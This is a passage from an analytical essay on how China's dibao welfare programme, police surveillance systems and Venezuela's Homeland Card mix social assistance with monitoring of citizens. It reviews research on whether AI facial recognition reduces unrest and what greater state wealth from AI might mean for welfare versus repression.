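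If she is right, the state got its quiet for very little money and without winning anybody over. Her interviews document the hardship in detail, but they cannot show that it stopped the protests. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, poorer people have more to gain from a revolt, so the same hardship could have made protest more likely.

### Neighbourhood staff as gatekeepers

Dibao tops up a household's income per person to the local minimum. Where the minimum is 400 yuan a month, a family of three living on 300 yuan each should receive 100 yuan each. People can claim only where they hold a residence permit, so a couple from rural Hebei who work in Beijing cannot get Beijing's more generous benefit.

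Pan compared 36 large cities and found that the dibao line was at or below what an average household spent on food. People still wanted to be on the rolls because recipients sometimes get one-off extras, from free light bulbs to the use of a flat they can let for thousands of yuan a month.

Dibao applications start with the residents' committee, an office of about five to twenty people that looks after several thousand urban households. It is not formally part of the government, but its leaders are often also the local Communist Party leaders. The committee collects the documents, checks the family's income and sends the file to the district for approval. Staff visit the home and question neighbours and employers, and some have gone to vegetable markets to judge what a stallholder earns. Many applicants work informally, so nobody can be sure of their income, and the committee's estimate often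 decides the outcome.

Pan uses an invented family of three to show how much freedom this gives the staff, who can reject or approve the same application and follow the rules on paper either way. If they see no reason to help, they can treat a television as proof of hidden income, count money from relatives as earnings, and leave the family to collect the official stamps alone. If the family seems likely to cause trouble, they can suggest that it keep the television somewhere else during the review and ask the relatives to stop sending money for a while. They can also help with the stamps and average out the months when its income was higher.

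### How many poor households it misses

The total number of urban and rural dibao recipients peaked at 75.8 million in 2011 and had fallen to 40.3 million by 2022, according to official figures in *Central–local relations, accountability, and defensive administration* (Wang and He, 2025). Urban dibao now reaches less than 1% of city residents.

A programme like this can miss poor households (exclusion error) or pay people who are not poor (inclusion error). Both errors are large. Wang and He cite separate estimates for the countryside and the cities. Leng's news report on Pan's research, *How China's 'dibao' social safety net is being used to silence dissent*, cites a 2012 study by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which found that only 20–30% of entitled households received the benefit.

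| Estimate | Poor or entitled households missed | Recipients who were not poor |
|---|---|---|
| Rural dibao (2019 study) | 87% | 82% |
| Urban dibao (2022 study) | 38–66% | 55–69% |
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (2012) | 70–80% | no estimate |

These figures probably overstate how often officials misapply their own rules. Officials count savings, cars and help from relatives, so a family that looks poor in an income survey may not qualify. But even by the lowest estimate, the cities miss more than a third of the poor.

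Errors on this scale could include a lot of political favouritism, but they are not evidence of it. Some local staff put their relatives on the rolls, which Chinese people call "favour dibao". In one well-known case, a village official gave dibao to the father of a vice minister. Other staff believed false claims, and some enrolled extra people because Beijing paid most of the cost.

### From poor relief to surveillance

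Pan's 2020 book, *Welfare for Autocrats*, offers a political explanation for some of these choices, starting with the Falun Gong protests of 1999. Followers of the spiritual movement alarmed the Communist Party by showing how many people could organise without its knowledge. Vortherms (2022), reviewing the book in *The China Journal*, explains that concern with social control then "seeped" into policies that had other purposes. Dibao's founders had hoped to promote stability by helping the poorest, but after 1999 officials increasingly used the programme to manage particular people.

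Neighbourhood staff steer dibao toward "targeted populations", the police term for people on a list for special monitoring, such as former prisoners and persistent petitioners. Equally poor people who are not on the list are less likely to get it.

The benefit then gives staff a reason to keep visiting. In *Repressing with Social Assistance*, a chapter of the book, Pan describes how dibao comes with efforts at "re-education", brings recipients into more frequent contact with the state and leaves them obliged to and dependent on it. She calls this repressive assistance. A man who has just left prison may welcome a visit from someone who helps with his paperwork, and the visitor also learns whether he has found work, who his friends are and whether he is thinking of taking a complaint to Beijing.

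Pan's dissertation emphasizes that the state needs good information before it can pay the right people to stay quiet, while her book emphasizes that the payments also help the state get information. These ideas are compatible but have different implications for AI. If the state needs information first, AI monitoring would make targeted aid much easier to run. But if the purpose of the aid is to get staff into recipients' homes, a state that could already monitor those homes would have less use for it.

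Vortherms asks where we should expect seepage. If concern with order can enter any policy, the idea does not explain why it changed dibao in particular. Pan mentions education and environmental management as other possible cases but says much less about them.

### Who gets the money

Pan's most direct evidence comes from a survey of 100 urban neighbourhoods in Hangzhou, Wuhan, Zhengzhou and Xi'an between March and June 2013. Local students interviewed 283 residents, and committee staff in 97 of the neighbourhoods. Pan wanted to know whether better-informed committees gave dibao to different people than less-informed ones did.

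Pan used block captains to measure how well informed each neighbourhood committee was. These volunteers, mostly retired women, pass on news about their neighbours. Almost every neighbourhood had them, but in many places the role was nominal. Pan counted a neighbourhood as well informed if all the residents interviewed knew it had block captains and at least a third could give their own captain's surname. About a third of neighbourhoods passed. She then asked the committees whether any former prisoners received dibao, since the Party regards former prisoners as a threat to order. Before the World Expo in Shanghai, for example, the city's justice bureau told officials to keep them out of petitions and protests.

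| | Well-informed neighbourhoods | Other neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that former prisoners receive dibao | 43% | 14% |
| Chance that disabled people receive dibao | 80% | 97% |

The second row supports Pan's argument. Neighbourhoods where block captains know everybody were less likely to have disabled people on the rolls. Former prisoners are often poor, so these captains could simply be better at finding poor people who qualify, but then they should have found more disabled people as well.

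The survey is small, though. Only 12 of the 78 committees that answered this question had any former prisoners on the rolls. The percentages in the table are estimates from a statistical model, and the true gap in the first row could be anywhere from 1 to 48 points. The measure of information often depends on whether one of three residents remembered a surname. Pan also did not know how many former prisoners lived in each neighbourhood, although in follow-up calls the committees that paid them were no more likely than the others to report having many. Governments everywhere try to help former prisoners settle, and some Chinese cities guarantee them dibao on release. Most of the committees that named a crime said it was drug use. Pan points out that the police also use drug detention centres to hold people whom they cannot prosecute, so we cannot tell from the label whether these recipients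 had been protesters.

The one-off benefits that come with dibao also seem to follow officials' worries. Pan used news reports to record the benefits that 36 large cities gave recipients between January 2008 and June 2013. Cities gave more before the yearly local political meetings, which officials regard as a sensitive time, than after them. Cities with more ethnic minority groups also gave more, even where there had been little protest. The link was weaker when Pan counted only members of the groups that officials consider prone to protest, and this weaker link could have been due to chance once she allowed for city finances and other differences.

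Targeted people probably receive only a small share of dibao money. In Pan's survey, 85% of the committees that answered had no former prisoners on the rolls. This is only a rough guide, because former prisoners are just one of the groups on the police list. The programme could still matter for control, because watching a few thousand people in a city does not take much money. But if the share is small, "welfare for autocrats" is a poor description of the programme as a whole.

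### Do recipients stay quiet?

Pan used a nationally representative survey and news announcements about dibao to test whether repressive assistance works. On average, it did not clearly reduce protest and similar activity among targeted people, but it did deter specific acts by individuals whom the state managed and monitored closely.

The average result may hide some effect. If staff give dibao to the people they worry about most, recipients start out more likely to cause trouble than non-recipients, and a payment that calmed them would only bring them down to everyone else's level. People may also be reluctant to admit in a survey that they have protested.

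But the second finding makes it hard to attribute recipients' restraint to the money. If they hold back only when somebody is watching them closely, the surveillance may be the main cause. To separate the two, a researcher would need to compare people who were watched equally closely, only some of whom received the payment. The evidence so far suggests that aid can help the police control particular people, but doesn't show that it buys their loyalty.

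Paying people who have already protested can lead to more protests. Pan retells a case from the political scientist Chen's 2012 study of petitioners. In 2006, a group of army veterans in a county in Jiangxi province petitioned together, and the county gave each of them dibao of 100 yuan a month. They petitioned again the next year and got 200 yuan a month, with an automatic rise of 15% every year. In 2010, thousands of veterans gathered in the provincial capital to sing revolutionary songs and ask for more. The veterans told Chen that they would never have received anything without petitioning.

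Leaders in Beijing knew about this problem, and in 2014 the Party's commission for legal affairs told officials to punish people who caused disturbances to get compensation. That leaves officials little room to use dibao to prevent protests, since they have to pay people who might protest but not those who just have.

### Anger among those who go without

Other poor residents can often see who gets the money, because neighbourhoods post recipients' names on public noticeboards. In Qingdao, residents complained to committees that the state was rewarding criminals while ordinary people got nothing. In the 2013 survey, a committee had a 55% chance of naming residents' complaints as a main difficulty where former prisoners received dibao, and a 20% chance where they did not. Having disabled recipients made no clear difference. The 55% is based on only about a dozen neighbourhoods, and the true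 gap could be from 3 to 64 percentage points.

Committees spend a lot of time calming people down. In Qingdao, staff and block captains visited one rejected applicant up to three times a day for a week. They usually succeed, but Pan also heard of a man in Wuhan who threatened to jump off his building, and of residents in Zhengzhou who blocked the committee's door and threatened its members' families. Even so, residents were about as likely to think their neighbourhood distributed dibao fairly whether or not former prisoners received it. Pan also found no clear difference in protest between the two kinds of neighbourhood in her interviews.

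In *Triggering Backlash*, another chapter of the 2020 book, she compared whole cities, using software to pick out real-world protests from a large collection of social media posts. Cities that gave more dibao to targeted populations had more protests about welfare. In a national survey, people in these cities also trusted the government less and thought it less capable, especially at providing welfare and responding to the public.

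The comparison does not prove that favouring targeted people caused the protests. A city with a history of unrest has more people on its police list and more reason to pay them, and its residents may already have distrusted the government. Social media is also an uneven record of protests, because censors delete posts and some cities have more residents who post. But the pattern fits the complaints in the neighbourhood survey, and a benefit that most poor families don't get is bound to annoy some of them.

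None of this suggests that dibao endangers the regime. The welfare protests stayed small and local, and Pan says that the disorder dibao aims to prevent does not directly threaten the Party's hold on power. Officials want to prevent it anyway, because a single protest can ruin an official's career. The findings are therefore about public order and bear on regime survival only if small protests would otherwise grow.

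### Officials who prefer to refuse

Fear of punishment can also lead officials to give dibao to fewer people. Beijing's rules forbid "stability dibao", which is given to people because they might cause trouble, and dibao given as a favour to relatives. In 2013, during Xi Jinping's wider campaign against corruption, the central authorities began sending inspectors to check for misuse. In one 2014 campaign, officials reviewed 64 million recipients and removed 4.2 million, only 257,000 of them because they had been wrongly included.

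Wang and He measured the effect of the inspections in 274 cities between 2009 and 2019 by comparing changes in the number of urban recipients in inspected cities with changes in cities that had no inspection that year. An inspection cut the rolls by about 5,100 to 5,400 people, roughly a tenth of the average city's total, and the effect lasted about two more years. The effect was larger where courts were convicting more officials of corruption. The two groups of cities had followed similar trends before the inspections began, which makes it more likely that the inspections caused the drop.

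Their interviews suggest why. A local official in Hainan province said that when inspectors find a mistake, the official has to recover the money from the family or repay it personally, so approving fewer people is safer. Wang and He call this defensive administration. One man lost his benefit because he owned a used car, which he had bought for 8,000 yuan and drove for a ride-hailing service to feed his family. An elderly couple lost theirs because the savings they kept in case they fell ill were 1,010 yuan over the limit.

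But the inspections cannot account for most of the decline in dibao. Wang and He's data contain about 166 cases of a city being inspected in a given year. At 5,400 people each, that comes to about 900,000 recipients dropped, even if none ever returned. The urban rolls fell by well over ten million between 2009 and 2022, and the decline began about three years before the inspections did. Fear could have spread to cities not yet inspected, which a comparison between cities would miss. Rising incomes must also have played a part, though Wang and He point out that the government's campaign against poverty took place mainly in the countryside.

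Pan's evidence may also be out of date, because her neighbourhood survey ended a few months before the inspections began. Since then, an official who gives dibao to a troublesome petitioner has had to worry about inspectors too. Refusing may now be safer unless the petitioner's papers are in perfect order.

### What a much larger budget would do

China could already afford to help many more people. Paying the 75.8 million people who received dibao in 2011 the 2022 average of roughly 6,200 yuan a year would cost about 470 billion yuan, or a third of 1% of China's 2025 output of 140 trillion yuan (National Bureau of Statistics, 2026).

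Wang and He's account therefore predicts that more money would make little difference to how many people get help. Central spending on dibao roughly tripled between 2009 and 2022, while the number of recipients fell sharply. Beijing relaxed the rules during the covid pandemic, but by the end of 2022 coverage had recovered in only three provinces. According to Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, the civil affairs ministry has again urged local governments to enrol everyone who qualifies, and says they have already received 141 billion yuan in relief funds for 2026. As long as officials are held personally responsible for every wrong approval, extra money should mostly go to larger payments for people already enrolled. To reach more of the poor, the government would have to punish officials for wrongly refusing people too, or give officials data they could safely rely on.

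Solinger's account also predicts little change, but because of what leaders want. If dibao exists to pacify people at the lowest possible cost, leaders would spend more only when they feared unrest, however large the budget. If AI put as many people out of work as the reforms of the 1990s did, she would presumably expect another round of small payments, which would stay small once the protests had stopped.

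On Pan's account, the effect of extra money depends on who gets it. If neighbourhood staff kept choosing recipients as they did in 2013, they would enrol more targeted people. That would increase monitoring, but also resentment among poor families who saw help go to people they thought less deserving. If the government instead paid every poor household, there would be little to resent, but staff would lose much of their influence over the people they watch. A former prisoner who is sure of getting the money has less reason to be polite to the block captain. The government could keep that influence only by threatening to take the benefit away.

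Pan expects regimes that are rich for their population, such as the Gulf states, to prefer paying everyone to working out who might cause trouble, though they might add selective benefits. She thinks finding potential troublemakers is slow and expensive because it depends on block captains whom the neighbours trust, and a state cannot create that trust by appointing more captains. But she also wrote in 2015 that phones, email and location data could change this dramatically.

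## Does surveillance add to welfare or replace it?

Pan thought phone and location data might make potential troublemakers easy to find. If so, a ruler could pay these people, as some neighbourhood committees do with dibao, or arrest them and spend less on keeping everyone else content. Xu argues in his 2021 article that most rulers will choose arrest. If he is right, better monitoring leaves citizens with less money as well as less freedom, and the generous surveillance state that Kulveit and colleagues imagine is unlikely to appear.

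### Paying everyone or finding the few

Xu divides a ruler's opponents into radicals, who dislike the regime strongly enough to organise against it, and moderates, who outnumber them but would only join a protest that others had started. A large protest needs both. People hide their opinions, so the ruler cannot identify the radicals and deal with them directly. He instead provides things that benefit everyone, such as schools, hospitals and a growing economy. These do not win over the radicals, but they satisfy enough moderates to leave the radicals without followers.

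Paying the radicals themselves would be a poor bargain. Winning over a committed opponent can cost far more than imprisoning one, and other people who see the payment may protest to get paid too, as the veterans in Jiangxi did. The two sides also can't trust each other to keep the deal.

Surveillance shows a ruler who the radicals are. He can then detain or harass them, which leaves the moderates with nobody to follow. This makes spending on the whole population less necessary for keeping order. Xu therefore expects places with better surveillance to arrest more individuals and spend less on the population as a whole. Xu adds that arrests could teach people to hide their views more carefully, which would make radicals hard to identify again. He therefore expects rulers to keep most arrests quiet and publicise a few as a warning.

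### What Chinese counties did with better police data

To test this, Xu used the Golden Shield Project, a digital surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. The first phase, which ended in 2005, equipped local police with databases of residents, tools for searching the internet, and identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. When a petitioner on the police list booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted police in the petitioner's home area, who sent officers to stop the trip. The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012.

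Counties suit the test because they pay for both policing and welfare, and they got surveillance systems at different times. Xu compared changes in counties that had a system with changes over the same years in counties that did not, the same method Wang and He applied to dibao inspections. The two groups had followed similar trends before the systems arrived, and past political arrests did not predict which counties became camera pilots.

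For security spending, Xu compared about 40 prefectures that won ministry awards for completing the first phase of the surveillance system with some 280 that finished later. After 2005, counties in the award-winning prefectures spent an estimated 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. A model that allows for each county's spending in the previous year gives 3.6%. He treats these as upper and lower bounds, and a third method gives 6.9%. The figures exclude the cost of the surveillance system, which the central government mostly paid for, but include ordinary crime-fighting. The data stop in 2007, two years after the first phase ended.

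The evidence on arrests comes from a US congressional commission's list of political prisoners, which gave Xu 4,531 usable cases between 2006 and 2017. The average county had 0.13 detentions a year. Counties that got cameras had about 0.1 more, so the rate nearly doubled. That is about one extra known detention per county every ten years, or about 60 a year across all the pilot counties. The true number is probably higher, since the list depends on human rights groups finding out about each case. Without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest, estimates of the increase range from 0.04 to 0.11 detentions per county a year.

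By 2017 the gap between camera counties and the others had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to avoid surveillance, but he cannot tell which from his data. Similarly, Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring makes Chinese citizens follow everyday rules more closely at first, but that this effect weakens as they get used to being monitored and reassess the risk of breaking the rules.

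The central question is what happened to welfare. Xu estimated the change in several budgets together for counties with a completed first-phase system.

| County budget | Difference from counties without a completed system, per year |
|---|---|
| Public security | 28.8 million yuan more |
| Welfare | 30.7 million yuan less |
| Agriculture | 9.9 million yuan less |
| Education | 4.3 million yuan less (could be chance) |

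An average county has about 500,000 residents, so the welfare shortfall comes to roughly 60 yuan per person. Welfare spending still grew in these counties, but more slowly than elsewhere. Xu does not think that the police simply took the money, because the shortfalls add up to about 60% more than the extra security spending. That total includes education, where the true difference may be zero, but without education the shortfalls still exceed the extra security spending by about 40%.

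The slower growth is harder to interpret. Xu's welfare figure combines dibao, pensions, and medical and unemployment insurance, most of which go to particular people. Growth would slow in these data whether a county had become stricter about individual claims or had stopped trying to please the public. Xu also cannot rule out that officials used surveillance to target benefits at chosen individuals. If they did, police data would have guided welfare as well as replacing some of it.

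The results for the camera phase raise a different doubt, because faster urbanisation could explain some of them. Pilot counties had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than the comparison predicts, 4.7% less grain and 10.8% less oil crop, but about as many school pupils and places in welfare homes. Xu uses the farm results to answer the objection that surveillance made local government more efficient, since street cameras in a city would hardly improve aid to farmers. But city cameras are also unlikely to reduce harvests. If the pilot counties were urbanising faster, their farm output would have grown more slowly even without cameras. Xu controls for population, land area and industry, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

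His evidence that surveillance increased targeted repression is therefore stronger than his evidence that it reduced welfare. He studied how local governments behaved before today's AI and did not measure whether surveillance helped the regime survive.

### A ruler with money to spare

Xu limits his theory to "recent stable, nonrentier dictatorships". Chinese counties fit this description. Their budgets are tight, and a county leader who saves on welfare can spend the money on a development project that may win him promotion. A government funded mainly by AI income would be a rentier state, so the theory does not cover it.

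A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows why the limit matters. Suppose that universal benefits cost *B* and always prevent an uprising. Repression costs *C*, which is much less, but the police find the organisers only with probability *p*. If they fail, the uprising costs the ruler *L*. Let *k* be what a marginal unit of money is worth to him. It is 1 for a ruler with a tight budget, and lower for one who has already paid for everything he cares about most. Paying everyone then costs him *kB*, while repression costs him *kC* + (1 − *p*)*L* on average. He prefers repression when

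*p* > 1 − *k*(*B* − *C*)/*L*.

If *B* is 1.0, *C* is 0.1 and *L* is 3, all in billions, a ruler with a tight budget (*k* = 1) prefers repression once the chance of finding the organisers exceeds 0.70. For a rich ruler (*k* = 0.2), the chance has to exceed 0.94. If new surveillance raised it from 0.5 to 0.8, the ruler with the tight budget would switch from payments to arrests, and the rich one would keep paying.

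Wealth therefore favours welfare, and better detection favours repression. AI might bring both, so the outcome would depend on the size of each change. If AI income made power more valuable, the ruler would lose more in an uprising. Doubling *L* to 6 raises the first threshold from 0.70 to 0.85, because he has more to lose by missing somebody. If people in a rich country expected larger benefits, *B* would rise, and doubling *B* lowers the rich ruler's threshold from 0.94 to 0.87.

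A ruler can also do both. Suppose, more realistically, that benefits alone leave a 20% chance of an uprising, that the police find the organisers 80% of the time, and that the two methods fail independently. The table shows the total cost to each ruler, including the risk of an uprising.

| Policy | Tight budget (*k* = 1) | Rich ruler (*k* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits only | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Repression only | 0.70 | 0.62 |
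| Both | 1.22 | 0.34 |

The ruler with a tight budget does best by relying on repression, as in Xu's theory. The rich ruler does best by combining repression with benefits, and would drop the benefits only if detection rose above about 92%. A rich state might therefore cut welfare if its surveillance became nearly perfect, but the Chinese results are a poor guide to what it would do before then.

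The illustration treats welfare and surveillance as separate purchases. In practice, governments increasingly run them through the same system.

### Checking the poor by database

Surveillance-enabled welfare means benefits that are granted, checked or withdrawn on the basis of digital monitoring of recipients. China has been building it for more than 15 years. The Shanghai government's *上海市居民经济状况核对办法* (2009), a city regulation, assigned special centres to check the income and property of people who applied for dibao (minimum income support), housing or help with medical and school costs. Staff could still visit homes and question neighbours, but they could also call up government records. In Jiangsu, the provincial platform connects to 10 provincial departments, 42 banks and the national securities registry, according to the government of Liyang, a city in the province, which presents the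 checks partly as a way to prevent petty corruption in poor relief.

Applicants have to agree to all this. In Cangshan, a district of Fuzhou, they sign the district government's *居民家庭经济状况核对授权书*, a consent form that opens their records at courts, banks, payment companies, and the police, tax, telecoms, energy, maritime and prison authorities. The consent lasts until the applicant leaves the programme.

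Database checks could make it harder to use dibao to manage troublesome people. The committee staff whom Pan studied could decide whether to count a gift from a relative as income. Under the 2021 rules for approving dibao from China's Ministry of Civil Affairs (*最低生活保障审核确认办法*), the county office decides, the township does the first review and the committee only assists. A bank transfer also looks the same in a database whether or not the applicant is a former prisoner. But an office that can see prison records can pick out former prisoners more easily than a block captain can. There are innocent reasons to check these records, since people in prison should not be drawing dibao, and the form does not show how officials use what they find.

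The Social Assistance Law, which took effect on 1 July 2026, puts such checks on a firmer legal footing. In *关于《中华人民共和国社会救助法（草案）》的说明* (2026), an explanation of the draft, China's minister of civil affairs, Lu Zhiyuan, gave the government's reasons for the law, saying that departments did not share information well, procedures were cumbersome and aid reached too few kinds of people. The law expands welfare along with monitoring by extending aid to households just above the dibao line and households with unavoidably high expenses, such as medical bills.

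Lawmakers and members of the public worried about privacy while the bill was under discussion. The committee reports published with Lu's explanation describe the changes that followed. Applicants have to report only circumstances relevant to their claim, and officials who leak personal information face penalties. Two days before the law passed, the committee also added a clause promoting information sharing across departments. The privacy rules therefore protect applicants mainly against leaks and unnecessary questions, while more of the state can see their data.

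China also monitors many people who have not asked for help. According to China's State Council, the national platform for low-income people covered over 66 million in 2023. Nearly 40 million of them received living allowances, and more than 4.6 million had no income and relied on the government for their basic needs. Officials included about 16 million others to keep them from falling back into poverty. By March 2024 the platform covered more than 80 million people, or 5.7% of the population, China Daily reports. The director of the ministry's social assistance department said people on the platform do not necessarily need aid.

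The number of people receiving regular support barely changed. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, reports 39.4 million low-income recipients and 4.82 million in extreme poverty, about 44 million in all. The platform therefore monitors roughly 36 million people who get no regular payment. Average dibao standards rose by about a fifth between 2020 and 2025. Monitoring has grown without replacing welfare. This does not refute Xu's claim that monitoring slows the growth of welfare, because national totals cannot show how fast welfare would have grown with less monitoring.

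Monitoring can help families in trouble. IPRCC's *Big data buzz prevents slide back into poverty*, an article from a Chinese poverty research centre, describes a platform in Guizhou, long one of the country's poorest provinces. The platform combines police, health, education, civil affairs and farming records to detect signs such as a jump in medical bills, a child leaving school or a damaged house. When a figure crosses a threshold, the system alerts a local official, who checks the case and can enrol the household for aid. This could help families that do not know the rules or are too ashamed to apply.

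But the visits do not end when the payments do. Huanqiu reports that the civil affairs ministry has told local governments to combine "big data" with "iron feet", meaning officials who visit people in person, and to keep monitoring those who have recently left assistance. This has a welfare purpose, since families who have just lost a benefit may soon need it again. It also preserves the contact with the household that Pan's repressive assistance depends on, without the cost of a payment.

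ORCA, an Indian research group that studies China, argues that the 2026 law ties welfare to state surveillance, because people can get help only by opening their finances to officials. Supporters of the law see little conflict between helping people and keeping order. An article in the newspaper 中国社会报 (2026) praises the shift from passive relief to actively finding people in need, and says that aid defuses social conflict and protects stability. Neither side shows that police use the welfare data to control protesters. Settling the question would require knowing whether the police can search the platform, and whether people on the police list gain or lose aid after they petition.

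Better data also does not help people whom the rules exclude. As ORCA points out, many migrant workers still cannot get help in the cities where they live, however poor the database shows them to be. The law does allow places that are able to gradually accept migrants who have a local residence card. It also lets each province set the amount of basic support, so people in a heavily indebted province may get less.

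### Venezuela's Homeland Card

Venezuela has gone further in using welfare to collect political information. Xu cites it as an example, although it is an oil state and his theory excludes rentier states. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office and distributed their names through the bureaucracy in a simple software program called Maisanta. Xu reports research finding that these voters' earnings then fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. The state used the list to punish people, and later built a system that also gave people food and money.

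Venezuela's Homeland Card is an identity document with a QR code that connects its holder to an online platform called the Patria System. *Venezuela* (2026), a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), explains that people need the card for government services, including CLAP boxes of subsidised food. To keep their benefits, they must update their personal details and answer surveys about their living conditions and what they buy. The system also collects details of their relatives, friends, neighbours and bank transactions, so it holds data on people who never registered. A Reuters investigation found that the card itself stores data including medical history, property and party membership, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Reuters Confirms the Carnet de la Patria Is Utterly Evil* (2018). The Chinese company ZTE built the database and a mobile payment system under a $70 million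 contract, according to OAS's *Preliminary Report on the Venezuelan Migrant and Refugee Crisis in the Region*.

Despite having this information, the government doesn't target the food narrowly at the poor. In a 2025 university survey of 11,352 households, cited by the EUAA, 82% of all households received CLAP boxes.

| Household | Share receiving food boxes, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Not poor | 63% |
| Poor | 84% |
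| Extremely poor | 87% |

The programme misses 13% of the poorest households, far fewer than dibao misses by any estimate, but it also feeds most households that are not poor. Some of the people it misses have opted out. Access Now's *Open letter on technology-enabled political violence in Venezuela*, from a digital rights group, says many people have stopped using the card and go without benefits because they distrust the government. About 540,000 fewer households received food boxes in 2025 than in 2024.

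An opinion piece, Caracas Chronicles' *The Carnet de la Patria Can’t Hold Us Down* (2018), predicted that such wide coverage would make the card useless for control. Officials could use the card to favour government supporters if only supporters held it, but not if nearly everyone held it and there was not enough to go round. This is a good argument about who gets onto the system, but it overlooks the threat of removing people, which becomes more powerful as more families depend on the food.

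People whose payments are blocked have to ask workers from the ruling party, the PSUV, to scan the card and restore them, according to *El Carnet de la Patria*, an article in the student journal Catalyst McGill. Xu objects to paying opponents because they can take the money and organise anyway. Digital payment partly answers this objection, since a state that pays monthly and can see what people do can stop the next payment. But opponents still have no assurance that the state will keep paying them if they behave. A state that stopped payments to everyone its software flagged would also, as in the invented city, mostly punish people who had done nothing.

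The link between the card and voting is harder to measure. At elections the ruling PSUV has set up stands called Red Points near polling stations, where voters can have their cards scanned. Catalyst McGill cites research by Penfold that associates the stands with higher turnout. But the party may have put them where it already had the most supporters, and a voter who fears losing food can still vote against the government if the ballot is secret. In 2019 the government denied discrimination and said that state institutions chose the recipients. Yet *Watch the Watchers* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found that the Patria website is registered to the PSUV, not a state agency. DFRLab describes the system as a tool for extracting data and for political manipulation.

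Venezuela's government also turned a complaints app into a tool for informing on dissidents. It launched VenApp in 2022 so that people could report broken water pipes and delayed trains. According to the EUAA, it added a way to report protests and dissidents in August 2024, the month after a presidential election, and in October 2025 President Nicolás Maduro asked for a feature to report "everything they see, everything they hear". Most households were receiving food boxes by 2024, but the government evidently did not expect food alone to keep people quiet. It also relied on detentions and surveillance, which is closer to the rich ruler's policy in the illustration than to the one Xu's theory predicts.

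Yet Venezuela was not rich, and the 2018 opinion piece describes a government that could afford to help only a few people. A shortage of money should push a ruler toward repression alone, but less so when welfare is a box of basic food, which costs much less than the schools and hospitals in Xu's theory. If *B* in the illustration is 0.3 instead of 1.0, even the ruler with a tight budget keeps paying until detection exceeds 0.93. Cutting welfare also weakens surveillance when the government uses welfare to collect data. If Venezuela's government stopped the boxes, many people would stop answering the surveys, and it would know less about whom to arrest.

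The system outlasted Maduro, who had expanded it. US forces removed him on 3 January 2026, and Delcy Rodríguez became acting president. In March, DFRLab found that the surveillance apparatus, which had cost over $1 billion, was still fully operational. The same month, a United Nations mission reported that the state's repressive structures remained in place and that there had been new politically motivated arrests since January, according to EU SEE (2026). Monitoring citizens could not protect Maduro from a foreign army, but Rodríguez inherited a working means of control. The EUAA cautions that information about the months since Maduro's removal is limited, so it is too early to judge whether her government uses the card in the same way, or whether the card helps it stay in power.

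## Does AI monitoring prevent unrest?

Xu found that Chinese counties with better surveillance detained more dissidents, but he did not measure whether they had fewer protests. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether facial recognition, which matches faces on camera to a database of known people, reduced unrest in Chinese prefectures from 2014 to 2020. They conclude that it did when conditions favoured unrest, and that selling it to the police made Chinese AI companies more productive.

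### Matching police contracts to unrest

To measure unrest, the researchers used GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports around the world. It contained 9,267 cases of local unrest in China over the period. To measure purchases, they searched almost three million government contracts for any that went to one of 7,837 Chinese companies making facial recognition products. Police and other security bodies had signed about 28,000 of the matching contracts. In August 2018, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

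Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by about 18 events (one standard deviation), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.7 contracts (0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, and the increase faded afterwards, so the police were probably reacting to events. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

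Spending on digital surveillance in general follows a similar pattern. It tends to rise in places with many protests, especially when the protests are violent, but the protesters' demands make little difference. Local officials seem to be buying protection against any kind of disorder, including protests over unpaid wages that have nothing to do with who governs China.

### Using the weather as a test

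Police buy AI where they have had unrest, so simply comparing places with and without AI would be misleading. AI could seem to increase unrest even if it reduced it. To find out whether AI reduces unrest, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which can provoke unrest but does not depend on what the police have bought.

Weather can affect protest by keeping people at home, slowing the police down, or causing hardship that makes people angry with the government. The researchers took 18 daily measurements, such as rainfall, wind speed and visibility, from 260 weather stations and used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather alone predicted little. It became useful when combined with whether people were protesting elsewhere in China on the same day, because a storm can only prevent a protest that people would otherwise have held.

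The result is a score for the unrest expected in each prefecture and quarter, based on the weather there. Local police cannot influence the weather, so differences in this score are close to random. The researchers then checked whether a rise in the score produced less unrest in places that already had more police AI. The table gives their estimates as numbers of events.

| Equipment the police already had | Extra unrest events in a quarter when the weather score rises by one standard deviation |
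|---|---|
| Average amount | 17 |
| More AI (one standard deviation) | 13 |
| More AI and cameras together (one standard deviation) | 6 |

AI alone cut the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest by about a quarter, and AI bought alongside cameras cut it by more than half. Cameras alone made no difference. One possible explanation is that cameras produce too much footage for people to watch, so they are of little use without software that can identify faces.

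Places that buy AI may also be richer or better run, which could keep them calmer. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and public banks, and found no clear effect on unrest. The results also didn't change much when they allowed for local output, population, government revenue or recent police hiring.

### How much the weather test can show

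The estimate for AI alone is imprecise. In two of the four versions of the calculation, it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. If AI had no effect, chance would still produce a result this strong up to one time in ten, and researchers usually want no more than one in twenty. The data are compatible with AI reducing the effect of the weather by anything from almost nothing to about half. The evidence for AI with cameras is stronger, but the range is also wide, with a reduction of anywhere from about an eighth of the effect to all of it.

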